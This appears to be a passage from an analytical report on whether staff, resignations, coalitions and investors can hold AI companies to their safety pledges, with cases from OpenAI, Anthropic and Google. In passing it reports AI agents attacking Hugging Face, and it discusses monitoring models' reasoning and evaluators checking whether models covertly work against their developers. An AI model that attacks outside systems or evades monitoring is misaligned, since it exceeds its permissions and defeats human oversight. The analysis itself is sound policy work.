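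A threat to resign avoids this problem while the leader believes it, because the critics still work at the company. Once they leave, the leader no longer has a reason to keep them happy. Losing them matters less if the company keeps hiring people who care about safety, or if the remaining staff become more worried as the models grow more powerful.

The best test would be to compare how many safety researchers leave before and after a company retreats from a safety commitment, and how many other staff leave over the same period. Press reports are a poor substitute because they miss people who leave quietly.

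### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to the Superalignment team, which Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* reports that both left in May 2024 and that OpenAI disbanded the team, saying it was redistributing the work across the company. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

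After the team's leaders had left, Fortune cited anonymous sources who said OpenAI had broken its 20% promise. Leike had not made that claim in what he wrote earlier that month.

OpenAI could argue in its defence that the promise covered four years, so it still had about three years to supply most of the computing power. The promised amount was also fixed as a share of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so keeping the promise should have become easier as the company grew. If OpenAI's total had grown tenfold, to use an invented figure, the promised amount would have been only 2% of the new total. But this defence became very weak once OpenAI had disbanded the team that was supposed to use the computing power.

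Sam Altman and Greg Brockman replied publicly to Leike that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating" its safety work, and that it was fine if meeting the company's safety bar delayed releases. Later that month OpenAI's board set up the Safety and Security Committee, with Altman as one of its first members. Neither the reply nor the committee restored the promise of computing power.

This is the clearest case of researchers leaving after a company failed to keep a specific pledge to them. It's less clear how much their departure hurt Altman. OpenAI lost two of its best-known scientists, and Leike joined Anthropic within weeks. But Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman six months earlier, so Altman may not have been sorry to see him go. Sutskever may also have left because of that quarrel, regardless of the computing power. And the two people with the most reason to keep asking for that computing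 power were no longer at OpenAI.

Dissent within OpenAI evidently continued after the departures. By the summer of 2026, senior researchers there were among those calling for ways to slow AI development. This counts against Axios's suggestion at the time that the departures could be a sign of a larger divide, but were at least as likely to be "the last gasp of dissent" over OpenAI's strategy of speed.

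### The exit agreements

In the same month, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI was threatening to take back departing employees' vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned, unless they signed highly restrictive non-disclosure agreements. The threat might help explain why people who left had kept quiet. Altman said he had not known about the clause and was "genuinely embarrassed" by it. According to Futurism, Vox then showed that he and other executives had signed paperwork implying they did know.

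OpenAI reversed the policy about a week after Vox's first report. It told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested shares and would not. It also released them from their promises not to criticise the company, except where the promise was mutual.

Vox's reporting probably caused this change, because the reversal followed quickly and addressed exactly what Vox had exposed. However, Altman's position was unusually hard to defend. He had already said the clause should not have existed, and the documents contradicted his account of what he knew. Many employees had shares at risk, so even those with no opinion about AI safety had a reason to object. Backing down was also easy, because OpenAI only had to give up a legal threat that it said it had never carried out, rather than a product or a training run.

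The agreements did not breach a public safety pledge, and Altman lost little beyond some credibility. But the agreements affected how much outsiders could learn about whether OpenAI kept its pledges. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Futurism, said that AI companies reassured the public mainly through voluntary commitments, and that the public had "no good way" to tell whether the companies kept them. He argued that employees therefore had to be able to speak without fear of retaliation.

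While OpenAI used these agreements, a researcher who left without complaint might have been satisfied with the company or just protecting valuable shares. After OpenAI reversed the policy, a quiet departure became slightly better evidence that the person had nothing serious to report.

### Mrinank Sharma's letter

Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic on 9 February 2026, fifteen days before the company published the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that dropped the pause pledge. *AI Researchers Resign From Anthropic and OpenAI Citing Safety Concerns* reports that he had led the company's Safeguards Research Team and planned to study poetry. NE Herald's *'World in peril'* (2026) reports that he wrote in a letter to colleagues that the world was in peril from AI and from "a whole series of interconnected crises".

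Many commentators suspected that Anthropic had compromised on safety. The timing fits, because many staff had already been able to read drafts of the new policy. But there is no report that Sharma accused the company of breaking a particular pledge, and given his broad worries about the world, he might have left even a company that kept all its promises.

If he did leave over the pause pledge, his resignation was too vague to punish anyone for dropping it, because recruits and investors can't hold a broken pledge against a leader if they don't know a pledge was involved. His colleagues may have known more about his reasons. There is no sign that his departure changed the new policy.

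### Jacob Coxon's posts

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 in seven posts on X. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were racing to get there first because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

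paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, a blog post about the resignation, put the views of Coxon's first post at 169 million within five days. Leike's resignation had reached 6 million and Sharma's about 1 million.

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He still held shares in OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic shares made his sincerity easier to believe, but a company of Anthropic's size could replace such a new researcher without much trouble.

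Senior colleagues agreed with Coxon in public, which was the larger problem for Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence, AI much smarter than people, pursue the aims its developers intend. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that concern was greater among more senior employees (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

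paddo thinks these replies, more than Coxon's message, explain why the posts spread so far. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* is less sure, and suggests that people may already have been alarmed by a recent AI breakthrough in mathematics or the attack on Hugging Face in July.

One Anthropic employee wrote that "Jacob took the group chat public", according to The Irish Times. Coxon seems to have helped with the coordination problem that Weeks described in autocracies, where people hide their doubts, so nobody knows how many others share them. After Hubinger and Marks had spoken, every employee at Anthropic knew that senior colleagues had the same fears and were willing to say so. Several researchers at other companies also went public that week.

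Executives responded too. According to The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), Altman told a company-wide meeting that OpenAI could slow its development, perhaps together with other companies. On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. He committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators (outside safety assessors with ongoing access similar to an employee's) even if its rivals did not. The next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

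### How much Coxon changed

The heads of the two companies had been growing more open to slowing AI development since July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so one resignation is unlikely to be the only reason they changed course within a week. That month Amodei, his co-founder Jared Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement saying that the industry might need the option of buying time to deal with emerging risks, according to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*. OpenAI also said in July that the world might need to pace AI development, according to CNA's *Altman tells staff OpenAI is open to slowing AI development*.

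OpenAI then paused some of its training in August, which was more expensive than anything executives announced in the week after Coxon's posts. Pachocki published his own call for voluntary slowdowns two days before Coxon resigned. When Altman endorsed Amodei's essay, he said pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

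Amodei says he changed his mind because of AI's growing role in building its successors and because of the Hugging Face attack. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) notes that his essay never names Coxon. This is weak evidence that Coxon didn't influence him, because a chief executive has good reasons not to credit someone who has just quit in protest. The statements from July and August are better evidence, because they could not have been responses to Coxon.

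Coxon's influence is clearest among his colleagues. Hubinger and Marks replied to him directly, so his posts prompted theirs. Amodei also answered questions about him on CNN. It is much less certain that the posts led to Altman's meeting, because the press reported only that it took place that week, and it may have come before them.

Amodei published his essay four days after Coxon resigned, when attention was at its height, and he may have brought it forward or made it more forceful because of the resignation. But a company would struggle to decide within four days to give outsiders employee-like access to its work. The Hugging Face attack and the debate that followed probably account for most of what Amodei proposed, though Coxon's resignation may have affected the timing. A draft from August would help to confirm this.

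Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a specific pledge. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners. Amodei could therefore easily agree with him without admitting that Anthropic had done anything wrong. According to Mint's *'World has to work together...'*, Amodei said on CNN that Coxon had been criticising the whole industry rather than Anthropic. That account was too favourable to Anthropic, since Coxon had written that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.

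The two men also wanted different remedies. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes a post in which Coxon said the solution might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Amodei wrote in his September essay that pacing did not mean halting training. In the November sequel, he called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That statement is much weaker than the pause pledge Anthropic had removed in February, which the company did not restore.

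Amodei seems to have faced few consequences for any of this. He remained chief executive, and Anthropic listed its shares in November. paddo concludes that Amodei's agreement with Coxon "cost nothing and changed nothing".

The second half of that verdict is too harsh. Anthropic had started to carry out the new pledge within two months, and by November it had begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei had said that the evaluators could talk directly to employees and publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control, and that the company could remove sensitive information but could not delete a finding for being unfavourable. If Anthropic keeps to those terms, a researcher who discovers that it has skipped a promised test will be able to tell someone outside the chain of command without resigning.

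## Staff who stay and press their employers

An employee who objects to a company's decision can also stay and argue against it. She keeps her access to test results and internal plans, which she would lose by resigning.

### Why executives listen to researchers

Few people can improve a leading AI model, and rival companies will hire them at once. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that competition for talent in the previous year pushed pay for the top researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Companies also let these researchers argue about AI fairly freely on X. An investor in OpenAI told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep such people.

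Most employees have much less leverage than that. A company can replace a sales engineer in weeks, and even researchers may become easier to replace as AI models do more of the research.

Pay can also discourage staff from using their leverage. When protests spread through the industry in September 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to The Irish Times. An employee who helped delay a model that month might have lowered the value of her own shares.

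The best evidence that a company has broken a pledge is often confidential, so an employee who shows it to outsiders gives the company a reason to dismiss her. If she leaves out the details, she can make only a vague accusation. A good researcher who is dismissed may soon find another job, but she loses her unvested shares and can no longer see what the company is doing.

### Google's weapons pledge

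In 2018, Google employees petitioned the company to cancel Project Maven, a Pentagon drone contract, and to publish and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. Google let the contract expire, but on military work it promised only not to build weapons, a narrower commitment than employees had requested. Sundar Pichai said the company would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and search and rescue.

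Google could afford to give way. Press reports at the time valued the contract at about $9 million, and Google's annual revenue was more than $100 billion. The principles may have cost it more that October, when it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also said it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required, and that alone might have been enough to make it withdraw.

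In May 2024 about 200 people at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, signed an internal letter saying that military contracts went against Google's principles. They asked managers to investigate and to cut off military customers. TIME reported three months later that the signatories had received no meaningful response. Google said it was complying with its principles, and the wording arguably supported that claim, because the company had promised not to build weapons but had never promised to refuse every military customer.

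On 4 February 2025 Google published new principles that left out its list of uses it would refuse. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on goals including national security. Employees posted sarcastic memes on an internal message board, and the president of the Alphabet Workers Union complained that the company had not consulted its staff. But staff did not petition or resign on the scale they had in 2018, and Google did not restore the list.

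Staff may have minded less. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made some people in the technology industry more comfortable with defence work, and Hassabis and Manyika offered an excuse that would appeal to them. But a change of opinion is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the DeepMind letter was only nine months old.

Protest had also become more dangerous. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people, by the organisers' count, after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a contract to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Google had also cut 12,000 jobs the year before. An engineer deciding whether to organise in 2025 knew that the company would dismiss protesters and could manage with fewer staff. (Google's defence was that the protesters had disrupted work, so a petition might have been safer than a sit-in.)

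Leaving had also become less useful. OpenAI had removed a general ban on military use from its rules in January 2024, and Meta and Anthropic had made their models available to American defence agencies that November. A researcher who quit Google over weapons would have had trouble finding a leading AI company with a stricter pledge.

The protesters of 2018 also had a particular contract to stop, Maven, and those working on it could refuse to continue. In 2025 Google deleted a paragraph from a policy. Nobody outside a small group could name a weapon that the company now meant to build, so most staff had no specific project to refuse. I think this matters at least as much as the dismissals, because it would have made organising harder even at a company with no history of punishing protest.

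### Letters across company lines

Google's staff had been pressing one employer. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter to the whole industry called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many dangerous things an AI company might do were legal. They asked companies to promise four things:

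- not to use contracts to stop people criticising the company over risks,
- to set up an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body,
- to support open criticism, and
- not to retaliate against people who go public with confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The measures staff wanted would have made breaches of other pledges easier to notice and safer to protest, but would not have committed a company to a particular safeguard. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline. California's SB 53 later gave staff part of what they wanted, but not protection for going public as a last resort.

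A far larger group signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition of July 2026, which asked the US government to pace AI development. In a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, counted 1,386 signatories and guessed that they made up 8–10% of all employees at the leading AI companies. OpenAI employees accounted for 394 of the signatures, according to Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

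That is many more people than work on safety at OpenAI, but far from the near-unanimous support for the staff letter of November 2023. The petition was also addressed to the government, and signing it did not commit anyone to resign or refuse work if nothing happened. It may help enforce pledges mainly because an employee who might protest about a broken promise now knows that hundreds of colleagues were willing to put their names to a related demand.

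Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The Irish Times reports that the group wants stronger safeguards and wants to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin told people thinking of quitting to consider what leverage they would have if they stayed.

A lone employee has to find allies after a breach, while the company is watching. The coalition could solve this problem by gathering allies in advance and agreeing on what would count as a breach. But employers' secrecy rules would still bind its members, so those at rival companies could not easily compare confidential evidence. The early reports on the coalition describe its aims but do not mention any company it has held to a promise.

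### Changes that staff claim to have won

OpenAI's researchers seem to have had more success in influencing the company's politics. They told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from opposing regulation and the candidates who supported it to working with legislators in several states. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, very late, a bill on independent auditing in California. Its president, Greg Brockman, also dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised.

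OpenAI gives a different explanation. A spokesperson told Curi that staff debate was good, but that "what we're seeing in our own technology" and the speed of its progress ultimately drove the company's positions. People close to the companies added that executives were responding to a political backlash and to the safety incidents, and wanted to influence the terms of regulation because some now looked inevitable.

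These explanations are compatible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a policy change would do a leader 10 units of harm, while refusing it would do him 8 units with legislators and voters and 4 more with his staff. He makes the change, because refusing would do 12 units of harm. Without the staff he would have refused, so they can fairly claim to have won, even though they supplied only a third of the pressure. If legislators and voters had supplied 11 units, he would have made the change whatever his staff thought. Outsiders who see only the change cannot tell which of these happened. One source close to the Trump administration complained to Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, which suggests that officials, at least, thought the staff mattered.

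Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Curi reports that Anthropic's researchers complicated the company's later efforts to reach a deal, without saying how. This comes closer to enforcing a commitment than the changes at OpenAI do, because the staff were defending limits that the company had already announced. But Dario Amodei had also defended those limits in public, and he may have held to them because he believed in them. There is no account of a compromise that he wanted and his staff prevented.

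Staff can more easily shape a new policy than punish a leader for abandoning an old one. They can campaign for a new policy while the leader is still deciding, and he can adopt the parts that suit him and take the credit. They usually hear about a retreat only after he has committed to it, probably for a strong commercial or political reason. Outside pressure may then work against the staff, as it did at Google in 2025, when the government was a potential customer for the work that the pledge had ruled out. Staff would then have to do the leader enough harm on their own to outweigh what he gained.

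Employees also need more evidence to show that OpenAI skipped a safety test than to argue that it should support a bill. They may have to discuss confidential records, and in October 2026 OpenAI showed how it could treat people it accused of mishandling such records.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had parted with three researchers. They were Jasmine Wang, who co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough), Mikita Balesni, who worked on alignment evaluations, and Tomek Korbak, who studied how to monitor models' reasoning. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, when it investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face in July.

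All three had been publicly critical. Balesni had written that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak had said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

Korbak and Balesni were particularly worried about chain-of-thought monitoring. Many models write out their reasoning in words before they answer, so a person or another program can read it and sometimes catch a model planning to misbehave. Some newer designs do more of this reasoning in a form that people can't read. The Information published an article about this concern and OpenAI's Astra model on 1 September (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

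On 8 October the three published a letter to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, the company's internal Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council. They asked OpenAI to keep its September promise to embed outside safety assessors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its most advanced models, and to let its researchers keep talking openly with outside safety experts. They also wanted clear rules for working with outside organisations, so that employees would not have to guess what was allowed.

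The researchers' accounts of their dismissals differ. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out. He said OpenAI cited only how he had communicated with METR, gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed OpenAI really fired him for raising concerns about monitoring for months.

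Balesni said OpenAI told him that he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. In the letter, the researchers said they were not the source for The Information's article. They said Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it and had kept his managers informed. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they also said they had coordinated with board members and senior executives on their contacts with outsiders.

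Wang said OpenAI's reason in her case was that she had gone into an executive's email. She told Financial Express that the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove her access, but it did not. Her phone mixed the executive's messages with her own, and she said she opened a sensitive one by mistake, told the executive immediately and asked IT again to remove her access.

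OpenAI first said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. On 9 October its research leaders said that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns, and said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for that. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct and several clear violations, but it has not publicly said what the misconduct or violations were.

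### What remains unproved

Nobody outside OpenAI can yet tell whether the company punished dissent or enforced a reasonable rule. OpenAI has not published its evidence, and it is unclear whether the company showed it to the researchers. The researchers' detailed denials are easier to test than OpenAI's general accusation, but they address only the charges the researchers say they heard. If there was another breach, as OpenAI claims, the public does not know what it was or how the researchers would respond to it.

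OpenAI also appears to have explained the dismissals inconsistently. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation, and Korbak says OpenAI gave him METR as the reason. Yet OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR when it spoke to Forlini. It may have wanted to avoid embarrassing a partner, found other conduct more serious, or decided to dismiss the three before settling on its reasons.

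Hundreds of OpenAI employees had signed the July petition, and there is no report that the company dismissed the rest of them, which counts against a general purge. It could still have singled out the most active critics. Wang's account also confirms that she opened a message she should not have seen, so her case is partly about whether an honest mistake deserves dismissal.

Critics of OpenAI often mention a precedent from April 2024. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner, who had worked on the Superalignment team, says this was a pretext and that OpenAI fired him for taking security concerns to the board. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI told Aschenbrenner exactly which action he was fired for, and that this made the company look worse. He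 suspects that it may have learned to say less, but accepts that a company can have legal and ethical reasons for keeping quiet about former employees.

The dismissals could discourage other employees even if OpenAI was right to make them. Colleagues don't know what, if anything, the three did wrong, so they can't tell whether their own conversations with METR are safe, and the cautious response is to have fewer of them. Mowshowitz observed that OpenAI's current employees had not commented publicly on the case. They may have been frightened, or persuaded by something they heard in private.

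In the invented example from the theory of audience costs, a fall in the chance of acting together from 0.3 to 0.2 was enough to make a leader break a pledge. Three dismissals could plausibly lower that chance by as much among people who had been willing to organise. They could also make some colleagues angry enough to join in. Wang urged employees to "take a stand now", but there is no public sign of a strike, a mass resignation or a petition for the three to return. Mishkin suggested that those who remained pace themselves, take a long lunch and call their mothers.

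SB 53 may not have helped the researchers much, because it does not cover reports to an outside organisation such as METR. It might more easily cover any contact Balesni had with directors, but he would still have to show that he was reporting the kind of danger the law covers and that OpenAI dismissed him for doing so.

### The promised evaluators

The letter's first request was soon tested. On 12 September Sam Altman had promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators and give them "employee-like access". The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR or limit what outside assessors could see.

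OpenAI did not end the work. On 16 November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, including METR. The table sets out the main terms. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe them in more detail.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, talking to staff whom OpenAI has approved |
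| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, with a fuller assessment planned for 2027 |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and publishes some findings |

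Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions.

These are substantial concessions. Transluce's staff will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and will read models' unedited reasoning. They take no payment from OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from what it publishes, but not findings that are merely unfavourable.

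But Transluce says its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's team members and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI keeps internal, though it can say publicly which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be less extensive than the one METR had proposed in October.

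Longer access would probably help outside investigators. The outside team that investigated the Hugging Face attack spent only six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones, and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records. One of its researchers said the agents' work was often wrong or missing important details.

Conversations with staff matter most for enforcing pledges. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors embedded at OpenAI seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they could ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

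Korbak concluded that the September promise had been "just an awkward overpromise" and that OpenAI was quietly retreating from it, a view NPR also reported. Mowshowitz was happier that the programme existed and thought the four assessors were good choices, but agreed that it did not meet Altman's commitment. That seems right for now, though OpenAI could still keep the promise, because Altman set no date and the company calls this a first phase. If the 2027 assessments have the same limits, it will be hard to defend OpenAI on those grounds.

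The researchers' letter probably did not bring about even these assessments. OpenAI's leaders were already finalising contracts with assessors when they replied to it on 9 October. The announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, links the programme to the outside assessments that OpenAI agreed to in the White House Accord. California sued OpenAI in the same week, alleging 80 incidents of lost control. Given these other pressures, a letter from three former employees was probably a minor influence, although it did put on record that insiders expected OpenAI to keep its September promise.

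The three bodies that received the letter have not published a reply. A research leader told staff in a memo that the company "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations, but executives had little reason to say otherwise. Under the new programme, Transluce can take disputes over access directly to the Safety and Security Committee and will give it a complete, unredacted report. Directors could therefore learn of a problem that OpenAI's managers would prefer to play down, and they have the power to halt a release.

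An ordinary employee has gained less. Suppose a tester who is not on OpenAI's approved list discovers that the company has skipped a promised test and takes the evidence to Apollo's on-site team. Under the terms NPR describes, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with her.

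## Investors as enforcers

Investors can punish a chief executive who retreats from a safety pledge by withholding money, voting against management, selling their shares or suing. But they will do so only if they object to the retreat, and most of them bought their shares to make a profit.

### Withholding money, voting and selling

Withholding money hurts a company most when it is short of cash and has no other source of funding. Anthropic was in neither position at the end of 2026. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September, according to The Tech Portal. In November it raised another $26 billion from six technology companies, and expected to keep about $79 billion from its public offering (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Together these come to roughly $237 billion, while about $70 billion of its contractual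 commitments fell due within a year. If an investor had refused to buy more shares that winter, Anthropic would still have had the money it needed soon.

Other investors can also replace those who refuse to buy. Anthropic had planned to sell about 825 million shares and sold 980 million, at a price above the range it had set. If a few funds had stayed away because of the abandoned pause pledge, Anthropic could have sold the shares they would have bought to other investors, perhaps at a slightly lower price.

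Shareholders of American companies can put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting, though the result usually doesn't bind the board. In December 2023 the investment firm Arjuna Capital asked Microsoft's shareholders to request a report on the risks of false information made with generative AI and the company's response to them. The proposal received about a fifth of the votes. Similar proposals at Alphabet and Meta in 2024 each received less than a fifth.

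Those totals understate support among outside shareholders at Alphabet and Meta, where founders hold many of the votes. If insiders with 60% of the votes oppose a proposal that wins 18% overall, 45% of the remaining votes support it. But the proposals were requests for information, not for any company to keep a particular safety pledge, so even a majority would not have penalised a leader for breaking one.

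At Anthropic, the founders can decide any such vote. Outside shareholders might hope the Long-Term Benefit Trust would act for them, but it may not fully control its four board seats. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* reports that the trust fills three of them alone. It nominates the fourth director, but needs the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control.

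An investor who sells shares because a company retreated from a safety pledge passes them to somebody who may not care about the pledge. The price falls only if buyers also object or expect the retreat to reduce profits. Share prices did not move significantly when companies missed their emissions targets. A lasting fall would hurt an AI company, because it pays staff partly in shares. But most of Anthropic's existing investors could not sell for up to 180 days after the listing, and those with more than 0.5% of the company could not sell for up to a year.

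### Why funders might oppose a pledge

In 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate safety pledges that reduced their returns. Only large technology companies and a few very big investors can pay for the computing power that a leading model needs. Hermle and Leicht reasoned that if Microsoft seriously believed a developer might withhold a finished model out of altruism, paying for that model would be imprudent and might even breach Microsoft's duty to its shareholders. Microsoft could instead fund a less scrupulous developer or build a model itself.

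Hermle and Leicht argued that a safety-minded company has to behave like any other or lose its place to one that does. Unusual corporate structures would not help, because backers could move the computing power and the researchers elsewhere. Their main example was Microsoft's threat to do this to OpenAI in November 2023. They also noted that Meta had no safety framework at the time and did not seem to have suffered for it.

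They accepted that profit and safety often go together, since a safe and reliable model is often the best product. But they expected the two to conflict when being first was so valuable that a company would gain by taking larger risks.

Anthropic's abandonment of its pause pledge fits the prediction but does not confirm the explanation behind it. No account of the change mentions an investor asking for it. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the change, said he wanted it because the next safeguards looked impossible to build in time.

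Investors have also tolerated more caution than the argument suggests. Kahn, in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, described Anthropic as worth $183 billion while it still promised to pause. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays Dario Amodei's list of choices that cost the company money, including very aggressive filtering of questions about biology, the delay of Claude Mythos and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that the costs were substantial. In November, two months after Amodei publicly called for slower progress, six companies invested $26 billion, including the chip suppliers Nvidia, Broadcom and TSMC.

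However, none of these investors had to accept a company that would stop while its rivals continued. Since October 2024, the pause pledge had included an exception that applied if rivals were careless. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that, apart from accepting embedded evaluators, the company will slow down only if the whole industry does. Hermle and Leicht seem right about a sacrifice as large as stopping alone, but too pessimistic about smaller ones. An exception tied to competitors' behavior already gives investors much of what they would have demanded.

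### The financial case for keeping a pledge

An investor who cares only about money can still have good reasons to want a cautious leader, since a serious accident could ruin the company. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also warns that it might discover a dangerous ability only after release and have to withdraw or retrain the model "at significant expense" (quoted in The New Republic, *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*).

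Business customers may also pay more for a company they trust. The blog post *Anthropic at $380 Billion* (2026) argues that legal and security reviews block more corporate AI deals than test scores do, so a slightly weaker model that is easier to govern can win the contract. It says Anthropic built its sales around this earlier than many competitors and made public commitments on safety testing part of what it sold.

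The third reason is staff. The OpenAI investor who told Axios in October 2026 that chief executives must prioritise safety was concerned that top researchers would otherwise leave. Anthropic similarly warns its shareholders that drifting from its mission could undermine the culture on which its success depends, according to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*.

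If this is right, a leader who breaks a safety pledge puts shareholders' money at risk, so they should want to replace that leader. Large pension and index funds have even more reason to object, because they own part of almost every other company that an AI catastrophe could damage.

But the strength of this argument depends on the odds. Take a company worth $1 trillion that could earn an extra $15 billion by breaking a pledge and releasing a model early. If there is a 2% chance of an accident that destroys the company, shareholders expect to lose $20 billion and should oppose the release. If the chance is 1%, they expect to lose $10 billion and should support it. (These figures are invented.)

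Shareholders would still support it even if the accident also did $10 trillion of damage to everyone else, because they can lose no more than their shares are worth. The expected damage to the public would be $100 billion, ten times the shareholders' expected loss. These investors restrain a leader who is careless with the company, but not one who takes risks that fall mainly on outsiders, which are the risks that frontier safety frameworks exist to control.

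The pledge does not affect either calculation. Shareholders would oppose the riskier release even if the company had never promised anything, so their opposition would not be an audience cost.

### What customers objected to

Customers' reaction to one of Anthropic's safeguards does not fit the argument about trust well. When Anthropic introduced version 5 of its Mythos and Fable models in June 2026, it said it would keep users' prompts and the models' responses for 30 days to check for misuse. Business customers disliked this, and in August OpenAI offered a service that kept no such data (Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*).

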